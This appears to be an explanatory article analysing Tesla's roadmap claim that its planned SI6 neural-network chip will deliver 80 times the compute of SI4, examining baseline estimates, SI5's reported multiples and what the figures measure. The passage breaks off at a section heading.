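# Tesla's SI6 chip and its promised 80-fold gain in computing performance

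## What Tesla announced in November 2026

SI6 is a chip that the American carmaker Tesla is designing to run neural networks, the kind of software that steers its cars and moves its humanoid robot, Optimus. Running a neural network takes a lot of simple arithmetic, which general-purpose processors do slowly. Tesla designs its own chips for this work, and SI6 is the sixth generation. The fourth, SI4, is in the cars Tesla sells today. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects volume production of the fifth, SI5, around the second quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Until autumn 2026 the three chips were called AI4, AI5 and AI6, and the first two had also been called HW4 and HW5.

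In November 2026, presentation slides listed a target for SI6 of 80 times the compute performance of SI4. Nobody can test that figure because no SI6 chip exists. In June the chip, then called AI6, was still in engineering design, according to *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The roadmap presents SI4, SI5 and SI6 as inference chips, while a separate chip, D3 or Dojo 3, is for training. Training means adjusting a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished network. Tesla's engineers train a network by feeding it recorded driving video in a data centre until it recognises pedestrians reliably. A car on the road does inference when it passes a camera image through that network and brakes for somebody at a crossing.

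The 80-fold figure comes from *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, a news article by Anton Shilov that Tom's Hardware published on 6 November 2026. Within days, ServerNews retold the article in Russian in *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), and 快科技 retold it in Chinese in *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), both including its details about memory, manufacturing and packaging.

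### The roadmap

| | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Inference | Inference | Inference | Training |
| Compute performance | Baseline | 40 times SI4 | 80 times SI4 | Not given |
| Memory | Baseline | 6 times SI4 | 9 times SI4 (8 in one passage) | Stacked memory, amount not given |
| Process node | 5 nm, apparently an error for 7 nm | 3 nm at TSMC, 2 nm at Samsung | 2 nm at Samsung | Not given |
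| Packaging | Conventional | Multi-chip module | Multi-chip module | Several chiplets |

The performance multiples for SI5 and SI6 are both relative to SI4, so SI6 would only double SI5's performance. Most of the promised gain would come with SI5, whose design Tesla has already finished.

快科技 gives two figures for SI6's memory. Near the top of its article, it reports nine times as much as SI4, but further down it reports eight times, for a total of 144 GB. Nine is probably right, because 快科技 assumes 16 GB for SI4, and nine times 16 is 144. ServerNews also reports nine times.

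The process nodes listed in the table are generations of chipmaking technology. The number in a trade name such as "2 nm" was once a measurement of something on the chip, but no longer is. A smaller number roughly means that a manufacturer can fit more transistors into the same area. Tesla plans to have its SI5 chip made in two versions, a "3 nm" one at TSMC of Taiwan and a "2 nm" one at Samsung of South Korea, and a buyer cannot tell from the labels alone which will run faster.

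Tesla designs SI5, and TSMC and Samsung are its foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The tape-out is when a customer hands over the finished design. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reported in July that SI5 had reached this point at Samsung, several months after it did so at TSMC. Sample chips, performance tests and work on the yield (the share of chips that come out usable) still lay ahead. 황 (2026), in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*, expected those steps to last until the middle of 2027, which puts planned volume production about a year after the Samsung tape-out.

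Packaging is the casing that protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. SI4 has a conventional package, in which the silicon sits face down on a small base with a grid of solder balls underneath. Tesla's present driving computer has two SI4 chips in separate packages on one board. SI5 and SI6 would use a multi-chip module, a single package that holds several pieces of silicon side by side and works as one component. Signals would have less distance to travel between these pieces than between separate packages. The reports do not specify how many pieces SI5 or SI6 would contain, or what each would do.

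D3 goes further in the same direction. Tesla describes it as a set of chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one large chip, with memory stacked in layers close by. ServerNews notes that Tesla did not disclose D3's computing power, memory capacity, process node or timetable.

### Where the slides come from

The slides are probably Tesla's, but the evidence for that is weaker than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware writes that Tesla "has disclosed" the roadmap and credits an image to the company, but the opening of the article doesn't name an event or a speaker. It quotes a post on X whose writer noticed the new chip names in "this latest presentation", which doesn't specify who gave the presentation or where.

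The retellings add no better information. ServerNews attributes the plans to Tesla and illustrates them with a stock photograph. 快科技 also begins by attributing them to Tesla, but its headline describes the roadmap as "流出", a word Chinese news sites often use for leaks. Later it says that an "alleged" Tesla slide wrongly lists a 5 nm process for SI4, which Samsung makes on a 7 nm process. Tesla should know how its own current chip is made, so the error is evidence against the slide's authenticity, but only weak evidence, because genuine corporate presentations also contain mistakes of this size.

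The slides fit what Musk had already said in public. By June he had promised that the sixth chip would double the performance of the fifth, as IT之家 reported, and 80 is twice 40. Samsung's role in making the chip was also public by then. This makes the slides plausible, but it also means that somebody outside Tesla could have put together much of the SI part from Musk's own remarks.

The roadmap's memory figures conflict with an earlier report. On 3 October, *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz, reported that Musk had cut the planned memory of both future chips, to 72 GB for SI5 and an expected 144 GB for SI6. That gives SI6 twice the memory of SI5. The roadmap gives it one and a half times as much (nine times SI4's memory against six), whatever SI4's memory is. At least one of these figures is out of date, misreported or for a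 different version of the chip.

The "SI" names follow a change of vocabulary that the US government made on 29 September 2026, so the slides most likely date from between then and 6 November. They cannot come from Tesla's shareholder meeting, the company's best-known occasion for such announcements that autumn, because it took place on 3 December. The event, the speaker and the exact date are not yet known, nor is whether Tesla published the slides itself. Until they are, the 80-fold gain is a figure that Tom's Hardware attributes to Tesla, which is weaker evidence than a number in a Tesla filing or a recorded speech would be.

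### From AI to SI

"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a November 2026 note, *What's In A Name?*, that the order did not change the legal definition. The administration uses the phrase for all AI, including spam filters. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human abilities, and the name of Tesla's chips does not refer to such a system.

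The order binds federal agencies, not Tesla, but Musk adopted the term anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that he had recently confirmed that SpaceXAI, the AI business of his rocket company SpaceX, will be renamed SpaceXSI. Tom's Hardware and the X post both treat the new chip names as part of the same change, and the post attributes them to Trump's wish to replace one term with the other. That explanation is likely, but it is the observers' interpretation, and these reports don't give Tesla's own reasons.

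The new name does not imply a new design, since Tesla also applied it to SI4, a chip that has been in its cars for years. The plans for SI6 are consistent with those for AI6. In June, IT之家 reported that Samsung would make AI6 at its Texas factory and that the chip would double its predecessor's performance. The November slides likewise describe SI6 as a Samsung chip with twice the performance of SI5. Tesla did change the design that autumn, when Musk reduced the memory, but reports of the cut still used the old names.

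Those names also stayed in use after the slides were shown. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), which covers the December shareholder meeting, refers to AI4, AI5, AI6 and a possible AI7. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports Musk describing the combination of superintelligence and humanoid robots as the only path he can foresee to a good future, but a few paragraphs later it still calls the chip for those robots AI5. Musk may have said "AI5" on stage, or journalists may have kept the name their readers knew. Either way, anyone looking for information about SI6 has to search for AI6 as well.

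### What the slides leave out

The roadmap promises an 80-fold gain in computing performance but does not specify the baseline. Tesla has published no official figure for the absolute speed of SI4, as 快科技 points out, and the slides give none for SI6.

The usual unit for such a figure is TOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second at peak. The chip in HW3, Tesla's third-generation driving computer, is officially rated at 72 TOPS. If a network needed one trillion operations to process a camera image, that chip could process at most 72 images a second, and fewer in practice, because no program keeps every part of a chip busy all the time. Tom's Hardware estimated between 17,280 and 46,080 TOPS for SI6, a nearly threefold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about SI4.

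Even an exact number of TOPS would mean little without the number format, that is, how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Calculations with the shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can do more of them in the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, a data-centre processor that 快科技 uses for comparison, performs 17.5 thousand trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format and 50 thousand trillion, nearly three times as many, in Nvidia's 4-bit format. If Tesla measured SI4 with 8-bit numbers and SI6 with 4-bit ones, part of the 80-fold gain would come from the switch, and nothing in the reports rules this out.

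Power consumption is also missing. A chip designer can increase speed by using more power, until the chip overheats or drains the battery, and a walking robot reaches that limit much sooner than a data centre. If SI6 drew ten times as much power as SI4, an 80-fold gain in speed would be an eightfold gain per watt. 快科技 gives an expected range of 250 to 800 watts for SI5, depending on the use, but no figure for SI6.

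Tesla also gave no price. It designs these chips for its own products and may never publish one, but cost will help determine whether SI6 goes into every car or only into machines that generate enough revenue to justify an expensive part. The only hint is 快科技's report that keeping the multi-chip module from SI5 should hold packaging costs to a reasonable level.

The reports also do not define "compute performance". It could mean raw compute, the peak rate of arithmetic, or effective performance, the speed at which the whole chip completes a particular task. The figures for SI5 suggest that the choice matters a great deal. The slides give that chip 40 times the performance of SI4, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that Musk put its raw computing power at about ten times SI4's. Both figures can be right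 only if the slides count something more than raw arithmetic or use a different baseline.

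## SI4, the chip against which the gain is measured

Tesla has never published SI4's speed, so the promised 80-fold gain has no official baseline. Outsiders have estimated the speed in two ways. Some multiply the official figure for HW3, the previous generation, by a ratio that Musk mentioned in 2024. Others count the arithmetic circuits on the chip. The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest.

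### HW3, the last generation with an official figure

In 2019, Tesla began shipping its cars with HW3, a computer with two identical chips. Each chip has two units built only for neural networks, alongside its ordinary processor cores. When Tesla presented the chip that April, it said each unit ran at 36 TOPS, according to Wccftech's *Tesla’s In-House SoC Is Built On 14nm, Has A 260mm² Area*. That makes 72 TOPS per chip and 144 for the computer.

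Running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying inputs by weights and adding each result to a running total. The Tesla engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference in 2019, found that this made up 99.7% of all operations in an example network. Each unit is therefore mainly a grid of 96 by 96 small circuits, or cells, that do nothing else. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* explains that in every clock cycle, the unit sends 96 input values down the columns of the grid and 96 weights along the rows. These 192 numbers give each of the 9,216 cells a different pair, which the cell multiplies before adding the product to its own total. When the totals are complete, the unit moves them out of the grid one row at a time for the finishing steps.

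The official speed follows from the size of the grid. Each of the 9,216 cells does two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock runs at 2 billion cycles a second:

9,216 × 2 × 2 billion = 36.9 trillion operations per second

Two units give 73.7 TOPS, and Tesla's figure of 72 comes from rounding each unit down to 36. This is peak performance, but WikiChip Fuse reports that Tesla usually kept at least 80% of the grid busy, which is high for a chip of this kind. The inputs and weights are 8-bit integers, so the number format behind HW3's figure is known, while most of the figures circulating for SI4 are given without one.

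### "Three to eight times better"

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 13 June 2024, Musk described Hardware 4, the generation with the SI4 chip, as "anywhere from three to eight times better than Hardware 3", depending on how one counts (Teslarati, *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript*, 2024). Tom's Hardware multiplied Hardware 3's 72 TOPS by this range to estimate SI4's performance at 216 to 576 TOPS.

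Musk did not specify whether he meant a chip or a whole computer, but the ratio is the same for both because both generations have two chips per computer. Either way, the estimate for a single SI4 chip is 216 to 576 TOPS, and the computer in a car would have 432 to 1,152 TOPS.

Musk's word "better" is vague, and he did not mention TOPS. In the same sentence he put the resolution of the new cameras at four or five times that of the old ones, and he went on to guess that Hardware 4 would "probably do about five times better", apparently at driving. Before the launch, Teslarati reported his forecast of a system "about four times more capable, roughly". These are a chief executive's impressions of a whole system, and Tom's Hardware converted one of them into a TOPS figure because it had nothing firmer from Tesla.

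### Counting the circuits

In February 2023 a Tesla hacker who posts as "green" published details of a Hardware 4 computer, and Tesla North's *Tesla Hardware 4 Leaks from Alleged Model X Refresh* (2023) reproduced them. Each chip had three neural-network units where HW3 had two, with a maximum clock speed of 2.2 GHz. Green judged the improvement a lot smaller than many people had hoped for.

In June 2023, Patel and Kostovic (2023) used such details to calculate SI4's speed in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*. They describe its design as very similar to its predecessor's, with the same grid of 96 by 96 cells. With that grid, three units at 2.2 GHz perform 121.65 trillion operations per second. This is about 1.65 times the speed of an HW3 chip, well below the threefold gain at the bottom of Musk's range.

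| | HW3 | SI4 |
|---|---|---|
| In cars since | 2019 | Early 2023 |
| Chips per computer | 2 | 2 |
| Neural-network units per chip | 2 | 3 |
| Clock speed of those units | 2 GHz | Up to 2.2 GHz |
| Ordinary processor cores per chip | 12 | 20 |
| Main memory per chip | Up to 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Power of the computer | 72 W, running Tesla's software | 160 W, from the label on the housing |

Both accounts could be right if Musk was measuring something other than arithmetic speed. Patel and Kostovic found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its main memory, had risen about 3.3 times. They took this as a sign that HW3 had often been waiting for data. A chip that spends less time waiting can finish a job three times as fast with much less than three times the arithmetic speed.

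The most commonly quoted figure is higher than Patel and Kostovic's. IT之家 gives about 500 TOPS and 32 GB of memory for SI4 at its launch, against 144 TOPS for HW3. Since 144 TOPS is the total for HW3's two chips, the 500 must also be for two, which leaves 250 TOPS and 16 GB for each. The number may go back to early articles about the teardown, since 42HOW, a Chinese car-technology site, expected a total of 300 to 500 TOPS from the same list of parts. Notebookcheck passed on a Korean industry report of 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS for SI5, five times the present computer, which implies 400 to 500 TOPS for the present one. This is weak confirmation, because someone could have got the Korean figure by multiplying the familiar 500 by five.

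| Basis of the estimate | One SI4 chip | Two-chip computer |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Kostovic's count of circuits | 122 TOPS | 243 TOPS |
| Three times HW3 | 216 TOPS | 432 TOPS |
| The commonly quoted figure | 250 TOPS | 500 TOPS |
| Eight times HW3 | 576 TOPS | 1,152 TOPS |

By the circuit count, two chips together reach 243 TOPS, almost exactly the common figure for one. Somebody may have mistaken the computer's total for the speed of one chip and doubled it again, although no source documents this. The common figure could also be correct. With three units at 2.2 GHz, a chip would reach 250 TOPS if each grid had about 19,000 cells, twice as many as in HW3, and the size of a grid is harder to check from outside than the number of units.

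A shorter number format would have a similar effect. If its circuits handled 4-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit rate, Patel and Kostovic's chip would reach 243 TOPS. The best evidence on SI4's format is indirect. At the 2024 meeting, Musk said that Hardware 4 was running Hardware 3 "in emulation mode", meaning it was using networks prepared for the older chip. Those networks used 8-bit integers, so SI4 can work with 8-bit numbers, but it is unknown whether it can work faster with shorter ones.

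The circuit count is the best supported of these estimates, because the number of units and the clock speed come from an actual board. If it is right, the SI4 baseline is lower than Tom's Hardware assumed, and any SI6 speed calculated from it will be lower too.

### One chip or two

The computer in a present-day Tesla contains two SI4 chips. If one SI6 chip has 80 times the performance of one SI4, a car with a single SI6 would have 40 times the computing power of a present-day Tesla, and a car with two would have 80 times.

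The slides probably use a single chip as the baseline. Tom's Hardware describes the gain as being over the "existing 4th Generation chip". The 144 GB of memory planned for SI6 also fits this reading, because it is nine times the 16 GB of a single chip. Nine times the 32 GB of a whole computer would be 288 GB, which nobody has mentioned. The memory figures are imperfect evidence, since the 72 GB reported for SI5 is not six times either amount.

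Musk switches between one SI4 chip and a pair as the unit of comparison. In April 2026, *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) listed SI5 at 8 to 10 times the raw compute of SI4 and also cited Musk for about five times the useful compute of a pair of SI4 chips. Five times a pair is ten times one chip, so the figures can agree, but a reader who misses the change of unit will think one is half the other.

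Tesla faced a similar dispute in 2019, when it compared its HW3 computer with Nvidia's Xavier chip. Tesla's computer ran at 144 TOPS and Xavier at 30, which made Tesla's nearly five times as fast. Nvidia objected in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* that Tesla had compared two chips with one. It wanted Tesla to use Nvidia's larger computer, Pegasus, which ran at 320 TOPS, more than twice the speed of Tesla's. Nvidia was defending its own products, but it was right to object to comparing two chips with one.

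Adding the two chips' performance together can also overstate the computing power available to a car. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, both chips in HW3 received the same camera images and each planned the car's actions independently, and a separate safety processor checked that the plans matched before the car acted. The second chip was a backup and did not make the network run faster. If Tesla still uses its SI4 chips this way, a network in today's car runs at the speed of one chip. A single SI6 would then run that network 80 times as fast, but the car would have no backup chip.

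### 7 nm or 5 nm

Tom's Hardware treats the slides' 5 nm label for SI4 as a mistake for 7 nm. Most of the other evidence for 7 nm predates the launch. All About Circuits reported speculation that Tesla would choose Samsung's 7 nm process over the newer 5 nm one because the older process's production problems were already solved and more of the chips would work. 42HOW's *Decoding Tesla HW4.0* expected the chip to come from a new Samsung plant in Texas that could make 7 nm chips. But that plant was due to start production in early 2023, and Tesla was already delivering cars with SI4 by that February, so the first chips must have come from somewhere else.

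Notebookcheck, however, gives 5 nm for the SI4 chip in the 2026 Model Y, which agrees with the slide. Yole Group sells a physical examination that could settle the matter. Its analysts photographed and measured the HW3 and SI4 chips with X-rays and electron microscopes.

Until somebody publishes such a measurement, the slide may well be right, so its 5 nm label is little reason to doubt that Tesla made the slide. Confirming the node would not change SI4's speed, only how much of the 80-fold gain could come from better manufacturing. A move from 7 nm to 2 nm adds more transistors than a move from 5 nm to 2 nm, so less of the gain would have to come from Tesla's design.

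### A baseline that improves through software

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that Tesla's driving software now runs on SI4 about ten times as efficiently as it did in early 2025. IT之家 reports him as saying that he had often thought the chip had reached its limit, and that each time the engineers found a way to double its performance again. He attributed this to training, saying that the more computing power Tesla uses to train a network in its data centres, the more efficiently the finished network runs in the car. IT之家 gives version 15 of the software as an example. Musk had said earlier that its network has about ten times as many parameters (chiefly weights) as version 14's and still runs on SI4 with capacity to spare.

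Musk did not define efficiency, and the tenfold figure comes only from him. The gain is unlikely to come mainly from keeping the circuits busier. If SI4 uses its grid as well as HW3 did, at 80% or more, perfect use would raise performance by at most a quarter. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from networks that need less arithmetic for the same result, or from numbers with fewer bits. Memory is also a constraint. In June, IT之家 reported that the newest version of the software already filled SI4's memory. A network with ten times the parameters will not fit unless Tesla stores it more compactly or clears out something else.

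None of this changes SI4's peak rate of arithmetic, which Tesla fixed when it designed the chip. The software each chip runs therefore affects the 80-fold figure only if that figure compares how fast the chips complete a task, rather than their peak rates. Suppose SI4 could process 10 camera images a second in early 2025 and can process 100 today, with equally good results. A future chip that processes 800 would be 80 times as fast as SI4 was then, but 8 times as fast as it is now. A fair comparison would run the same network on both chips, but the reports of the roadmap do not mention a network.

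The baseline began to drift before 2025. In mid-2024, SI4 was emulating HW3, so its extra circuits brought drivers little benefit, and Musk announced that Tesla would start training separate networks for it later that year. A task-based baseline from that period would be close to HW3's performance, which would make almost any new chip look impressive.

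## SI5 and the claim of a 40-fold gain

Musk claimed a 40-fold gain for SI5 a year before the roadmap slides appeared. On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, he said the chip would be 40 times better than SI4 "by some metrics". He attributed the gain to Tesla's detailed understanding of its own software and hardware, but did not name the metrics. Later in the call, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he repeated the figure and then lowered it, saying, "Let's just say safely, it's a 10x improvement."

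Others soon dropped the qualification. Tom's Hardware headlined its report of the call *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant*, and the roadmap slides of November 2026 list the 40 without qualification. Any doubt about what the 40 measures also applies to SI6's 80.

### Eight times five

According to 快科技, Musk calculated the 40-fold gain by multiplying an eightfold increase in computing power, from a denser manufacturing process and more execution units (the circuits that do the arithmetic), by a fivefold increase in speed from improvements to the silicon. Musk gave neither factor on the October call, but the technology site Dataconomy included the same eightfold figure for raw compute in its article about the call.

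Dataconomy also reported that SI5 would have five times SI4's memory bandwidth, and somebody may have confused this figure with the other reported five. Multiplying eight by the bandwidth figure to get 40 would be a mistake, because a chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity determines how long a task takes. If a task took SI4 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and, in parallel, 80 milliseconds of reading, SI5 would need 10 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 16 for the reading. It would finish in 16 milliseconds, five times as fast as SI4.

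The two fives are more likely a coincidence. Dataconomy attributes the 40-fold gain to changes in operations that had slowed SI4, and its main example is softmax.

### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 100%. Most recent neural networks use it to weight the parts of their input against each other. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the share of score xᵢ is

e^xᵢ ÷ (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

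where e is about 2.718. Suppose a driving network has scores of 2 for a pedestrian, 1 for a parked car and 0 for a tree. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the pedestrian 67%, the car 24% and the tree 9%.

The grids in Tesla's chips multiply and add, but softmax also needs powers of e and a division. According to a summary of a video on the website Lifeboat, SI4 runs softmax in software on its ordinary processor cores, which takes 40 steps, while SI5 would run it in hardware in a few. The summary is a weak source, although Dataconomy also names softmax as a bottleneck. The delay on SI4 may be longer than the 40 steps themselves take, because the data has to travel from the neural-network units to the cores and back, and the grids may sit idle meanwhile.

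How much a faster softmax speeds up a whole network depends on how much of SI4's time it takes. Assume that SI5 needs 4 steps instead of 40, and also completes each step eight times as fast. Softmax would then run 80 times as fast as on SI4, and everything else 8 times as fast. If softmax takes a share p of SI4's time, the gain for the whole task is

1 ÷ ((1 − p)/8 + p/80)

| Share of SI4's time spent on softmax | Gain for the whole task |
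|---|---|
| None | 8 times |
| 20% | 9.8 times |
| 50% | 14.5 times |
| 80% | 28.6 times |
| 89% | 40 times |

Even on these generous assumptions, a 40-fold gain needs a task on which SI4 spends almost nine-tenths of its time on softmax or something equally slow. Parts of Tesla's software may fit that description, and Musk's "by some metrics" would cover them, but a complete driving network probably doesn't. If SI4's grids are as busy as HW3's were, at 80% or more, softmax and all other delays take up at most about a fifth of its time, and the gain is just under the tenfold Musk called safe. The share of time lost to delays could be higher, because networks rely on softmax much more than they did when Tesla designed HW3.

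### What Tesla removed from the chip

On the October call Musk also said that Tesla had deleted the GPU and the image signal processor, both of which SI4 has. A GPU is a graphics processor that can do many similar calculations at once. Musk considered it redundant because SI5 "basically is a GPU". The chip's neural-network units do the same kind of parallel work. An image signal processor turns a camera's raw readings into a clean picture, for instance by reducing noise and correcting colours. A neural network can learn from the raw readings, so it doesn't need the clean picture that people do. Alvarez reports that the neural-network part of SI5 takes over the work of both blocks. Musk said that the full list of deletions was long, but he named only these two.

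Removing a block frees space on the silicon, but Musk talked more about the wiring it saves. If every block has to exchange data with every other, ten blocks need 45 connections and six blocks need only 15. Musk compared the connections to highways, which designers have to build wide everywhere if they don't know how much data will flow between any two blocks. He said Nvidia faces this problem because its many customers have different requirements. Tesla designs only for itself, so it can leave out whatever its software does not use.

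As a result, Musk said, SI5 fits into half a reticle, with room to spare for the connections to memory. The reticle limit is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can expose in one shot, about 858 square millimetres, so half a reticle is about 430 square millimetres. HW3's chip measured 260 square millimetres. Smaller chips cost less to make because more of them fit on a wafer and a speck of dust ruins less silicon.

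These deletions probably account for little of the factor of five. They increase speed mainly by making room for more execution units, which already count towards the factor of eight.

### Other multiples since October 2025

| Date | Gain over SI4 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 40 times "by some metrics", "safely" 10 times | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Up to 50 times | Performance |
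| April 2026 | Up to 40 times | Speed in certain scenarios |
| April 2026 | 8 to 10 times | Raw compute |
| April 2026 | About 5 times a pair of SI4 chips | "Useful" compute of one SI5 |
| October 2026 | About 10 times | Computing power |
| November 2026 (roadmap slides) | 40 times | Compute performance |
| November 2026 | About 10 times | Raw compute |
| November 2026 | Up to 50 times | Overall performance, with chip and software designed together |
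| November 2026 | Roughly 12 times | Not stated |
| December 2026 | An order of magnitude | Computing power |

The lower figures agree well. Alvarez's April 2026 figure of 8 to 10 times the raw compute covers both the eight in Musk's calculation and the ten that EconoTimes reported in December. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) gave a gain of about tenfold after Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026, and 凤凰网科技 reported the same from the December shareholder meeting. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the "roughly 12 times" to Musk without saying when he said it or what he was measuring. The same sentence gives about ten times as Tesla's own figure.

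Musk's higher figures usually come with a condition. When he announced the chip's tape-out in April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* limited the 40-fold gain to certain scenarios. EconoTimes reports that the 50-fold gain is a maximum that depends on designing the chip and its software together, and that Musk expects it to vary by task. Reports of the slides, however, give the 40-fold gain without any condition.

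The 50-fold figure was in use before November. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says* used it on 1 February 2026. It may come from the same calculation as the 40-fold figure, with ten times the raw compute instead of eight and the same factor of five, but neither report explains it.

The comparison with a pair of SI4 chips is the hardest to reconcile with a 40-fold gain, because it implies at most a tenfold gain over a single SI4. Musk's use of the word "useful" suggests that he meant the work a chip gets done, not its peak rate. If so, the tenfold figure already includes the benefit of the faster softmax.

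Lee (2026), in *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*, reported in August that Musk expected SI5 to deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products in cars and robots, potentially at about a tenth of the cost. Musk had made almost the same forecast in October 2025, when he added that "the proof is in the pudding" because Tesla still had to make the chip. Neither ratio helps to check the gain over SI4, because both compare SI5 with Nvidia's products.

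### From multiples to TOPS

The most common estimate of SI5's speed is 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS. HardverFokusz published it on 3 October 2026 without a source. The website Teslamagz gave the same range in its account of the October 2025 call and called it roughly five times SI4's raw computing power, but the range is not in the call's transcript. The Korean industry report that Notebookcheck passed on gives the same range and factor of five, and may be the original source.

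Somebody may simply have calculated it. The usual figure for one SI4 chip is 250 TOPS, and multiplying that by 8 and by 10 gives exactly 2,000 and 2,500. The estimate is therefore consistent with Musk's figures for raw compute, but it may not be independent evidence for them. Other estimates of SI4's speed lead to very different results:

| Estimate for one SI4 chip | Multiplied by 8 to 10 | Multiplied by 40 |
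|---|---|---|
| 122 TOPS (count of circuits) | 976 to 1,220 TOPS | 4,880 TOPS |
| 216 TOPS (three times HW3) | 1,728 to 2,160 TOPS | 8,640 TOPS |
| 250 TOPS (commonly quoted) | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS | 10,000 TOPS |
| 576 TOPS (eight times HW3) | 4,608 to 5,760 TOPS | 23,040 TOPS |

快科技 estimates SI5 at 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS, which is 40 times the lowest and highest figures derived from HW3. This is probably five times too high, because 快科技 itself says the chip's computing power rises only eightfold. The other factor of five comes from wasting less time, which does not raise the peak rate. Multiplying the same baselines by eight gives 1,728 to 4,608 TOPS.

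Musk's comparison of the SI5 with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, also supports the lower range. According to Alvarez, Musk said one SI5 would roughly match an H100 at inference. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 2,000 TOPS for 8-bit numbers. An SI5 with 8,640 TOPS in the same format would be more than four times as fast, so Musk would have had little reason to call the two comparable.

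This comparison is hard to reconcile with the circuit count, the best-supported estimate of SI4's speed. That count would give SI5 only about 1,000 to 1,200 TOPS, half the speed of an H100. Either SI4 is faster than the count implies, or Musk was comparing how quickly the two processors run Tesla's networks rather than their peak rates.

Lifeboat's summary also gives an increase from 500 to 5,000 TOPS, which it calls a 40-fold improvement although it is tenfold. Since 500 TOPS is the usual figure for a computer with two SI4 chips, the 5,000 may be for two SI5 chips, which would make 2,500 for each, the top of the commonly cited range.

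### The chips that exist so far

In October 2025 Musk was still spending almost every weekend with the engineers designing SI5, so his figures of 40 and 10 were both predictions about an unfinished chip. He announced the tape-out on 15 April 2026 and posted a photograph of a sample. Tom's Hardware describes it as a single processor surrounded by 12 memory packages from the South Korean manufacturer SK hynix, all on one base. This may be the multi-chip module mentioned on the roadmap slides.

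The sample is older than the announcement. It is marked "KR 2613", which Tom's Hardware takes to mean the 13th week of 2026, at the end of March. A foundry needs weeks or months to turn a design into a chip, so Tesla must have sent out this design well before April. EconoTimes calls the April tape-out "final", and the photographed chip may be an earlier trial version. Tom's Hardware could not tell which foundry made it. TSMC is more likely than Samsung, because Shilov did not report the tape-out at Samsung until July.

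The status of the TSMC version is less clear than it was in the spring. On 27 November, Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, passed on a Taiwanese newspaper report that Global Unichip, a TSMC affiliate, had won design and manufacturing work on SI5. If design work remains, Tesla may be revising the chip it taped out in April.

Tesla has not published a speed measured on any sample.

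## What the 80-fold figure counts

The 80-fold figure on the roadmap slides is almost certainly double SI5's 40-fold figure, because Musk had promised for months that SI6 would double SI5's performance. It therefore measures the same thing as the 40, most likely the gain on the operations that suit the new chips best. SI6 would then have about 16 to 20 times SI4's raw compute and might run a complete driving network about 20 times as fast.

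### Twice SI5

The most precise version of Musk's promise is in a post of 19 March 2026, reported in Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases expectations for Tesla’s AI6 self-driving chip*. Musk expected SI6 to fit into the same half reticle as SI5 and use the same manufacturing process. He thought a single SI6 had "the potential to match a dual SoC AI5", meaning a pair of SI5 chips working together. By June IT之家 had dropped the word "potential", and the slides also state the doubling without qualification.

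Musk's conditions exclude the two usual ways of making a chip faster. With half a reticle, SI6 would have no more silicon than SI5. Its transistors would be no smaller either, since Samsung plans to make both SI6 and its own version of SI5 on a 2 nm process. Tesla would have to get the doubling from the layout of the circuits, the clock speed or the number format.

Two chips that share a network also do slightly less than twice the work of one, because they spend time exchanging results. So SI6 could match two SI5s without being quite twice as fast as one.

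Doubling Musk's other figures for SI5 in the same way gives different multiples for SI6. The 8 to 10 times he gave for raw compute becomes 16 to 20 times. In November IT之家 cited him as saying SI5 would have 12 times SI4's computing power, which would put SI6 at 24 times. The 50-fold overall gain that EconoTimes reported would put it at 100 times. Tesla could have put any of these numbers on the slide and traced it to something Musk had said.

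### Three meanings of "80 times"

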